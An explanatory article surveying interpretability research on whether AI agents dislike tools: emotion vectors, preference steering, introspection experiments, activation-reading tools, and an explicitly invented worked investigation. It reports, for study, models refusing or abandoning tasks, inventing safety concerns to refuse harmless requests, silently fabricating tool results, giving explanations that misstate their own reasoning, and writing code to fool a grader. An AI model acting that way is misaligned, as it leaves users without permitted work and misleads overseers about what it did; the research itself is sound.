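People who say that an agent hates a tool often have an emotion in mind. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with a list of 171 words such as "calm", "proud" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The team averaged the activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

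$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}.$$

They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would depend less on topic and style.

The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol, feel great and want more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increases the "terrified" reading in the later layers, although the user still sounds cheerful.

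To connect emotions with preferences, the team wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

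These correlations may not reflect how the model values an activity. Fraud against elderly people is a hostile act, so the "hostile" vector might respond only to the activity's content. The steering results are therefore more informative. The team steered half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, steering one of them would change its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors the team tried, the emotions that correlated most strongly with preference also changed it most when steered ($r = 0.85$).

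This is good evidence that emotion representations can affect what Claude says it prefers. But the model only named an activity and never had to do it. The steering was also strong, at half the average size of the activations, compared with the 6% that was enough in Gemma. Steering the words "format data into tables" towards hostility may also change what the model takes the activity to be, so that it rejects something more unpleasant than the activity described.

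Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude, but similar vectors exist in open models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that vectors computed from pictures steer which emotion a model such as Qwen3-VL names. The paper compares these vectors with random vectors of the same size. It measures the model's judgements of emotion, not its choices between tasks or tools.

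### No lasting mood found

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude, one that would reflect a character's emotion at every word, whether or not the emotion mattered at that point. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On similar dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotional content. The team suspects that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

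They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably either represents it in a form that a linear probe can't read or reconstructs it when needed by attending to earlier text. So an agent's frustration with a failed search need not persist as a mood, because the model can attend to the failure in the conversation whenever it considers searching again.

Just before Claude replies, the emotion vectors reflect the reply it is about to write more than the message it has just read. Readings at that point had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. An investigator studying an agent's response to a broken tool should therefore take readings at the start of the agent's next turn, not on the text of the error message.

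### A broken tool that the agent kept calling

The system card for Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model tried to answer a simple question with bash, a command-line tool, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed, while the "desperate" vector rose gradually over the run. The model tried to retrieve the output through file names, network ports and internet address lookups, and wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". The "sorry" vector rose near the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

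The agent kept using the tool, though someone who had seen only the emotion readings might have predicted that it would stop. The task required the tool and there was no substitute, so the case can't show whether the agent would have switched to a second command line. It does show that an agent can have a strong reading on a negative emotion vector without avoiding the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village similarly kept clicking while it complained of system failures.

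Anthropic recorded these activations but did not change them, so their role in the run is unknown. They may have driven the increasingly strange workarounds, or they may have reflected a text that now contained hundreds of failures and the word "desperate". In another transcript, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose through the failed attempts, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and jumped again when it doubted that this would work. The timing suggests a link between the state and the shortcut, but the prospect of success changed at the same times and could explain both.

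Several Anthropic employees also reported that the model sometimes gave up on a task, said it was too difficult and refused to continue. The company's monitors for expressed emotion did not detect these cases. Apparent distress and task avoidance can therefore each occur without the other.

A useful experiment would give the agent two identical command lines, make the first one fail repeatedly, and record when the agent switches to the second. If the "frustrated" reading predicted the switch better than the number of failures, and lowering that reading through steering delayed the switch, the emotion representation would have a causal role in avoiding the tool. If the number of failures predicted the switch just as well, the emotion representation would not be needed to explain it.

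### Engaged or pleased

Anthropic also compared emotion readings with preferences across the 3,600 tasks. It took each reading at the last token before the model replied to a request to do the task. The table shows the emotions with the highest and lowest correlations in four models.

| Model | Higher on preferred tasks | Lower on preferred tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | surprised (+0.42), ecstatic (+0.39), exasperated (+0.39) | indifferent (−0.61), resigned (−0.54), sluggish (−0.51) |
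| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ecstatic (+0.62), surprised (+0.58), alarmed (+0.49) | compassionate (−0.57), skeptical (−0.53), self-conscious (−0.52) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | surprised (+0.44), enraged (+0.44), inspired (+0.39) | self-conscious (−0.61), docile (−0.52), skeptical (−0.37) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | awestruck (+0.50), amazed (+0.49), infatuated (+0.47) | indifferent (−0.61), resigned (−0.54), docile (−0.54) |

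The emotions on preferred tasks are intense but not always pleasant. Preference correlated with emotional intensity (arousal) at +0.35 to +0.43 in all four models, while its correlation with pleasantness (valence) ranged from −0.14 to +0.22. Anthropic interprets this as heightened engagement with preferred tasks, many of which involve hard problems or people in trouble.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which pleasant emotions were associated with preferred activities and unpleasant ones with the rest. But the questions differed. The 64 activities included deliberate extremes, from earning someone's trust to defrauding the elderly, and the model read them as things it might feel something about. Most of the 3,600 tasks came from ordinary use, and the model was about to do them. Mythos Preview's favourites included a worried owner's question about a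 sick dog, which is not a blissful task.

Choosing between two search tools is much more like the ordinary tasks than the extreme activities. If the pattern carries over, an agent that avoids a tool is more likely to show high readings for "indifferent" or "resigned" than for anger. A high "frustrated" reading may even mean that the agent is still fully engaged, as it was during the 847 attempts.

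As with Sonnet 4.5, a reading may reflect the user's emotion and not the assistant's, and Anthropic doesn't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

### Reluctance that only shows when the work is optional

An agent's unfavourable valuation of a tool may not show in the call log if the agent follows instructions. Eleos found a possible example in Mythos Preview. In interviews, the model said that it would do certain kinds of work only reluctantly, and one version named corporate "positivity-speak". When Eleos tested this with actual requests, the model wrote such text without protest if instructed to, but declined many of the same requests when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks.

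This comparison separates reluctance from ordinary obedience better than counting completed tasks does, and it would be easy to apply to tools. An investigator could tell the agent that the user doesn't mind whether it consults the search tool, and say the same about an equally useful database. If the agent then dropped the search tool but kept using the database, the instruction to be thorough had been masking a difference in how the agent treats them. The cause could still be a belief that the tool is unreliable, or a judgement that this kind of search is pointless, so the result would justify looking inside the model but wouldn't settle whether the agent dislikes the tool.

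### What carries over to tools

The method for measuring preferences carries over most readily. Given a search tool and an equivalent twin, one could fit

$$\Pr(\text{search} \succ \text{twin}) = \Phi(\mu_{\text{search}} - \mu_{\text{twin}} + \gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is positive or negative depending on which tool comes first in the list. Without equivalent tools, the utilities would mostly reflect which requests the experimenter happened to choose, because the value of a calculator depends on whether there is anything to calculate.

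None of these studies fitted utilities to tools, so it is unknown whether a preference vector trained on tasks would predict tool utilities. Tools differ from tasks in that they are a means to what the user asks for, and they are listed near the start of the prompt. The same internal state might represent preferences for both, or the model might compute a tool's value only when there is a request to match it to. A researcher could start by applying the existing task probe to prompts that each offer one tool, then checking whether its scores predict the model's choices between twin tools.

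A test of tool preference would need to control carefully for the order in which the tools are listed. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's state at the end of a prompt into a run that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, and this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the second run listed two different tasks instead, the copied state still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. Part of the state therefore encoded something like "take whatever is in this slot". In an agent that favours the first tool on its list, that signal could be mistaken for a valuation of the tool.

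A steering experiment would also need to check whether the model is avoiding the tool because it is refusing the request. On harmful requests, adding the preference vector raised Gemma's compliance from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify this. If subtracting the vector from a tool's description stopped the calls, the model might value the tool less, or it might now treat the call as forbidden. Offering a second, equally risky tool would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that is refusing should avoid both tools, while one that only values the first tool less should still be willing to use the second.

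## What self-reports and activation-reading tools can and cannot show

An agent's explanation of why it avoids its search tool is weak evidence about whether its reluctance reflects a real internal representation, because the model writes the explanation as it writes everything else, as a likely continuation of the conversation. The conversation includes the earlier tool calls and errors, so the model can compose a plausible reason from them, as an outside reader could. The DeepSeek model that Yin questioned, for example, never mentioned the order of the tools.

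### Explaining a method the model didn't use

Simple arithmetic provides a clear example of a mismatch between what a model does and how it explains itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and followed which features influenced the answer. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens.

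The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where they questioned the model, so it hadn't switched to the schoolbook method there. This kind of tracing only yields hypotheses about the original network, but the researchers also tested the table directly. In a related task, where the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, swapping one table feature for another changed the last digit as predicted.

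Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, while training shapes its method of adding by rewarding correct predictions. Its explanation therefore may not match its method. Likewise, an agent can say it avoided a search tool because the tool was slow, as a frustrated programmer would, whether or not slowness affected its choice.

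The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be just as misleading. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles choosing a tool from a list. Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows out of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

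### What models can detect about themselves

Self-reports sometimes depend on the state they describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with concept injection. The experimenter steers the model with a vector for a concept such as "bread", tells it that someone may be injecting thoughts, and asks whether it notices one. The experimenter knows which vector was injected, so they can check the answer. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

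Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own output. The model must also have an internal representation of being in that state, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Opus 4.1 met the third condition because it reported the injection before it had written anything about the injected concept. An agent that explains why it avoids a tool after reading its own call log does not meet that condition.

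Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about its own actions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intentions therefore drew on its earlier activations as well as the text, although its claim to have intended the word was false.

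Later work found that noticing an injection is easier than identifying what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B, with and without its refusal direction.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept |
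|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each measure | 31.7% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% |

When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because under one injection setting Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. An agent might likewise detect that something is unusual and guess "the search tool is unreliable" because that is the most familiar explanation.

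The Gemma results also give a reason to distrust denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection to features that respond to the injection and suppress other features that would otherwise promote the answer "no". Removing the refusal direction made detection much more common, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for weaker signals in the scores that a Qwen 32B model gives to possible answers. According to Ferrara's summary, the model denied the injection in its replies while its intermediate layers carried signs of detecting it. An agent's statement that it has no preferences among its tools may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

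Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect interventions on their activations at all. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers added a third option, manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell this apart from an injected thought. General sensitivity to anything odd would explain these results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that models' privileged access to their own states is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

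### A state that changes choices and goes unmentioned

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) offers the closest published parallel to an unreported reluctance. Earlier researchers had found a "pain" direction in open models by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of sadness, fear and similar states. Ferrara added this direction while a model worked on a neutral task, then asked it whether anything had changed. Because the model could have inferred a change from its own odd wording, Ferrara also showed it the same altered answer without steering and compared the two reports.

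Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials, but the pain direction still affected its choices. Given one button that would delete the user's photographs and another that would turn on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. A linear probe at the point where the model began its report told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

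"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. Steered models wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain, so their failure to say "pain" is weaker evidence against their self-reports than it seems. But the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models hardly ever reported injected sadness or fear either, beyond what could be inferred from their own text. After some training, they could report the injected state correctly on every new task, so the information was available but they didn't use it in their ordinary answers. An agent could therefore represent a tool unfavourably, avoid it for that reason and still say that it has no objection to it. Ferrara tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

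*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging self-reports by whether they share computational structure with the decision they describe. If an agent avoids a search tool, a researcher could find an internal state that controls whether the agent uses it, then alter that state while the agent explains its choice. If the explanation changes to match, it depends on that state. If the agent still gives the same reason, the reason probably has another source.

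### Tools that put activations into words

Researchers have also built tools that read a model's activations without relying on its self-reports. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations they receive as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. Sparse autoencoders, which Tatsat and Shater used to study tool calls, can serve the same purpose if each feature has a short label.

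The natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. One, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into text, and the other, $R$, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose an activation occurs mostly in conversations about failing software. The phrase "frustrated with a broken tool" might be enough for $R$ to recover it, even if the activation only helps the model format an error report. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but adds more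 unsupported details.

These tools can still reveal things that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that needed a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations during the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Scores on this test varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the autoencoder.

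The autoencoder's descriptions were less useful for answering a question about causes. Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that had a wrong option marked as correct, and a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had caused the model's error. Changes to the autoencoder that improved most other scores did not improve the score on this test. The test with invented results required only a description of what the activations contained, but this one required knowing what the model would have done without the mark. Explaining why an agent avoids a tool likewise requires knowing what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

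### CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested all three tools on questions of this second kind, using behaviours that models showed without special training. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates the one-change-at-a-time prompt edits that help explain avoidance. It has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
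2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often that behaviour occurs.
3. **Investigate.** An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate changes.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

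In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it. Another investigation was about why a model had invented a file name for a tool call. The prompt included the instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

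The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call one of the activation-reading tools up to five times. The table shows the agent's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

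| Predicting agent | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also tried a second target model, different numbers of tool calls, and prompts that an AI agent had optimised overnight, but found no benefit. They did not let the predicting agent steer the model or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The negative result therefore applies only to reading activations.

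#### Why the readouts didn't help

The outputs usually described both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but both were generally visible in the transcript already. The researchers examined 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found an autoencoder description that stated the causal link between the feature and the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these claims and for 30% of claims in which the edit made no difference, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could predict from the transcript.

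The activation-reading tools improved some of the agent's answers and made others worse. In one case, the description correctly revealed an association that Gemma had memorised. In another, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up goals for the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the description of a different tool, where it was the default value. The autoencoder described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers, and "xqc" is one. After reading this, the agent lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

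Users sometimes defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that others can test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools are needed for this when the behaviour is already known. In one published example, a model silently ignored a wrong result from a calculator, and the autoencoder's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate that example, and asked for possible causes. Both models ranked that explanation first in all ten attempts.

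#### How far the result carries over

In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why activation-reading tools might work better in other settings. Most behaviours that CHIVE found were fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses the tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a better-defined internal representation. In those investigations, researchers also often want to know what the model believed, not what it would have done under a different prompt, and they may focus on unusually specific outputs.

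The tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or an odd habit. In those tests, the readout often contained a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt, which revealed what the model was hiding. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the readout.

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the paper, co-author Samuel Marks adds that the tools should be most useful where behavioural tests are hard to build. For example, a model might avoid serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to stage a convincing real opportunity. Still, the team considers the tools' failure on simple behaviours a bad sign for harder ones, and recommends treating causal claims based on their outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

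Most of the rival explanations for why an agent avoids a tool are similar to CHIVE's simple cases. An investigator can test these explanations by reordering a list, rewording a description or deleting an old error message, and has little reason to expect that reading activations would work better. Reading activations is more likely to help in testing whether the agent assigns the tool a low value, because no single prompt edit is certain to remove that valuation without changing anything else.

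### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and trained them on the measured results. Both models improved substantially at this on new investigations, including ones built from a different source of prompts. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's on the same transcripts.

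The improvement carried over to a kind of question that wasn't in the training data. A user described a personal dispute and added an opinion about who was at fault, and the researchers asked the model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, up from none.

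The training probably taught the models how models like them tend to behave, rather than how to look inward. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama-3.1-8B, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In narrower tests, other researchers have found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, so the question remains open.

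Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they misled stronger models, though they helped weaker ones predict the effects of edits. If an agent skips its search tool, it is therefore better to ask "Would you have searched if the earlier error message had been missing?" than "Why didn't you search?" The answer to the first question is also easy to check by deleting the message and running the agent again.

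### From a readout to a test

Suppose a natural-language autoencoder describes an agent's activations as "frustrated with the search tool after repeated errors". The errors are in the transcript, so the description may be restating the transcript instead of detecting a separate state. The investigator should first ask someone who has seen only the transcript to guess why the agent stopped searching. If that person also says "frustration", the description has given the investigator no new hypothesis.

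The next step is to compare runs in which the agent gave up with runs in which it met the same errors and kept searching. If frustration appears in the autoencoder's output just as often in both, it doesn't distinguish the two groups. If it appears much more often before the agent gives up, the hypothesis becomes more interesting, but the state could still be a by-product of the decision to stop.

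Only an intervention can show whether the frustration contributes to the avoidance. The investigator could use steering to lower the frustration reading, as in the proposed test with two command lines, while leaving every error message in place. If the agent then searched more, and steering with random vectors didn't have the same effect, the frustration would be part of the cause. If the agent resumed searching only when told that the tool had been repaired, a belief that the tool is broken would be the better explanation.

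## A worked investigation of one avoided tool

In this invented case, a team runs an agent on an open-weight model, so the team can read and change the model's activations. The agent has two tools for reading web pages, "browser" and "fetch", which both take an address and return identical text. Over 200 tasks that each need one page, the agent calls "browser" 24 times and "fetch" 176 times, and someone on the team says the agent doesn't like the browser. Every number in this section that isn't credited to a named study is also invented.

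An agent with no preference between the tools would call "browser" about 100 times. The observed share is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. Each task ran in a new session, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The equivalence of the tools also rules out some other explanations. If the agent thought it could answer without the page, or rarely called any tool, it would neglect "fetch" too.

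Several explanations remain. "Fetch" comes first in the tool list and has the plainer description. At the start of every session, the agent also reads a memory file that includes the line "browser timed out twice on Tuesday".

### Predictions before results

The team writes down what each explanation predicts before running any tests, because otherwise it could read almost any result as dislike. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, similarly ask researchers who call AI systems anxious or helpless to name the rival theories in each study and choose tests for which those theories predict different results. Of the 43 studies they audited, only three tested a theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

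| Explanation | After exchanging the names, the agent neglects | Equal wording and order | Memory cleared | Only "browser" offered | Evidence that "browser" is reliable | "Browser" made cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or order of the list | "fetch" | Neglect ends | Neglect continues | Calls it | Unclear | Unclear |
| The note about timeouts | "browser" | Neglect continues | Neglect ends | Calls it | Unclear | Unclear |
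| "Browser" treated as forbidden | "browser" | Neglect continues | Neglect continues | Skips it | Neglect continues | Neglect continues |
| Fixed habit of writing "fetch" | "browser" | Neglect continues | Neglect continues | Calls it | Neglect continues | Neglect continues |
| Belief, from training, that browsers are unreliable | "browser" | Neglect continues | Neglect continues | Calls it as a last resort | Neglect ends | Unclear |
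| Low valuation of "browser" | "browser" | Neglect continues | Neglect continues | Calls it as a last resort | Neglect continues | Neglect ends |

### Changing the prompt

The team first swaps the two tools' names without changing their descriptions or list positions. The agent now calls the tool named "browser" on 38 of 200 tasks (19%, interval 14% to 25%), so the neglect followed the name. If wording or order were the main cause, the agent would now be neglecting the tool named "fetch". However, the note about timeouts also mentions "browser" by name, so this test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the note.

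Next, the team gives both tools the same description and input field, and lists each one first in half of the runs. The agent picks "browser" 34 times (17%, interval 12% to 23%), so wording and order explain little of the neglect.

The investigation might well have ended here with a real agent, because edits to descriptions strongly affected tool use in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models sets of five interchangeable tools and rotated the list so that each tool came first once per request. When they scrambled the description of the most popular tool in each set, about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to a different tool on average. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects, so the invented agent is unusual in how closely its choices depend on a tool's name.

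The team then replaces the memory file with notes of the same length about unrelated matters, since removing a history can change tool use by itself. The agent now picks "browser" 46 times (23%, interval 18% to 29%). The rise from 17% could be chance, and most of the neglect remains. Clearing the memory is still worth doing in general. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a study in which an analysis of failures suggests that agents carrying summaries of earlier versions hold outdated beliefs about which tools exist and don't check the current list.

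The two entries in the list now differ by a single word, so any remaining neglect must come from how the model responds to "browser" and "fetch", which it must have learned in training. Training can create such preferences. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one tool's documentation, that tool's share of the choices in its set of five tools rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Their experiment doesn't show whether the model had acquired a habit, a belief or a valuation.

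### When "browser" is the only tool

The team now offers one tool at a time. The agent calls "browser" on 186 of 200 tasks and "fetch" on 192, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent evidently doesn't treat "browser" as forbidden, and the general tool-call state that Gong and colleagues found isn't preventing the agent from calling it.

These tasks required the page, though, and an agent that follows instructions may call a tool that it values little. So the team repeats the runs with a user who says that looking at the page is optional. The agent calls "browser" on 58 tasks (29%) and "fetch" on 112 (56%). It is now choosing no tool over "browser". This makes it less likely that the agent merely ranks "fetch" above "browser", but it would behave the same way if it believed that browsers often fail.

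### Reading the activations

The obvious probe would use the activations to predict which tool the agent will call next. In the original log, a classifier that always answered "fetch" would be right 88% of the time, so a probe with 90% accuracy would barely improve on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a classifier that always gives the most common answer and one given only the prompt text.

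The text classifier could plausibly do as well as a probe here, because the word "browser" alone predicts the neglect. The team therefore makes up 60 names for page-reading tools, such as "web_view" and "http_get", and measures which ones the agent prefers when choosing between two. The team then shows the model one task and one tool at a time, and trains a linear probe to predict how popular that tool's name was, using half of the tasks and 30 of the names. The test is to predict which of two names the agent neglects on tasks from the other half.

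| | Familiar names, new tasks | New names, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 91% | 78% |
| Classifier on a text encoder's output | 90% | 62% |

The near tie on familiar names is uninformative, because both classifiers could have memorised the list. On new names, the probe leads by 16 points. Each name appears in 29 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The team therefore computes the uncertainty by resampling names, which gives an interval of 5 to 27 points. A similar precaution in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, resampling tools, widened an interval from about ±7 points to about ±20.

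The probe is therefore detecting more than the word "browser", but a better text encoder could have found the same thing. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that its own probes' advantage over a text-only predictor doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

The team uses only the training half to choose which layer to read, since picking the best layer on the test data would inflate the score. If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, the team should take readings both before and after the reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models decide to speak up or stay silent, probes beat a text classifier only modestly before the reasoning but substantially after it.

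### Steering in both directions

The probe may be reading a state that has no effect on the agent's choice, so the team tests this by using the probe's direction as a steering vector. They add the vector to the "browser" entry in the tool list while the agent chooses between the two tools. They set its strength in advance to the average gap between the probe's readings for "fetch" and "browser", so that "browser" gets the reading "fetch" normally has. This keeps the intervention close to what ordinary prompts produce.

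If the reading determines the choice, equal readings should lead to an even split. When the readings are made equal, the agent's use of "browser" rises from 23% to 46%. Subtracting the vector instead lowers it to 6%. With twenty random vectors of the same length, it stays between 17% and 29%, about the variation expected by chance.

Random vectors of equal length are a fairly weak control, because they may disturb the model less than a learned vector does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also used stricter controls. Across 109 steering settings in four models, learned vectors moved the target behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels or random vectors scaled until they disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the learned vectors did. The team also runs the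 shuffled-label and scaled random controls, and the agent's use of "browser" stays between 16% and 30%.

A control can also fail to find an effect because the test is too insensitive. *SteerCheck* (2026) addresses this by planting directions whose overlap with the target is known, then reporting the smallest overlap the test detects.

The team next checks what else the steering changed. On 200 sums, the agent calls its calculator 183 times without steering and 181 times with it. Malformed calls, which Chen and colleagues saw when they steered too hard, rise from 2 to 3. The agent answers 84% of questions about the pages correctly without steering and 83% with it. On a set of maths problems that wasn't used to choose the steering strength, its score falls from 71% to 70%.

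The last test is needed because a vector can pass the checks used to tune it and still harm performance on other tasks. Raj chose steering strengths that kept estimated losses within 3 points on three standard benchmarks. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was clear in only 14 of 56 settings. The invented agent shows no such drop, so a general loss of competence doesn't explain why steering changed its choice of tool.

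### Giving the agent a reason to revalue the tool

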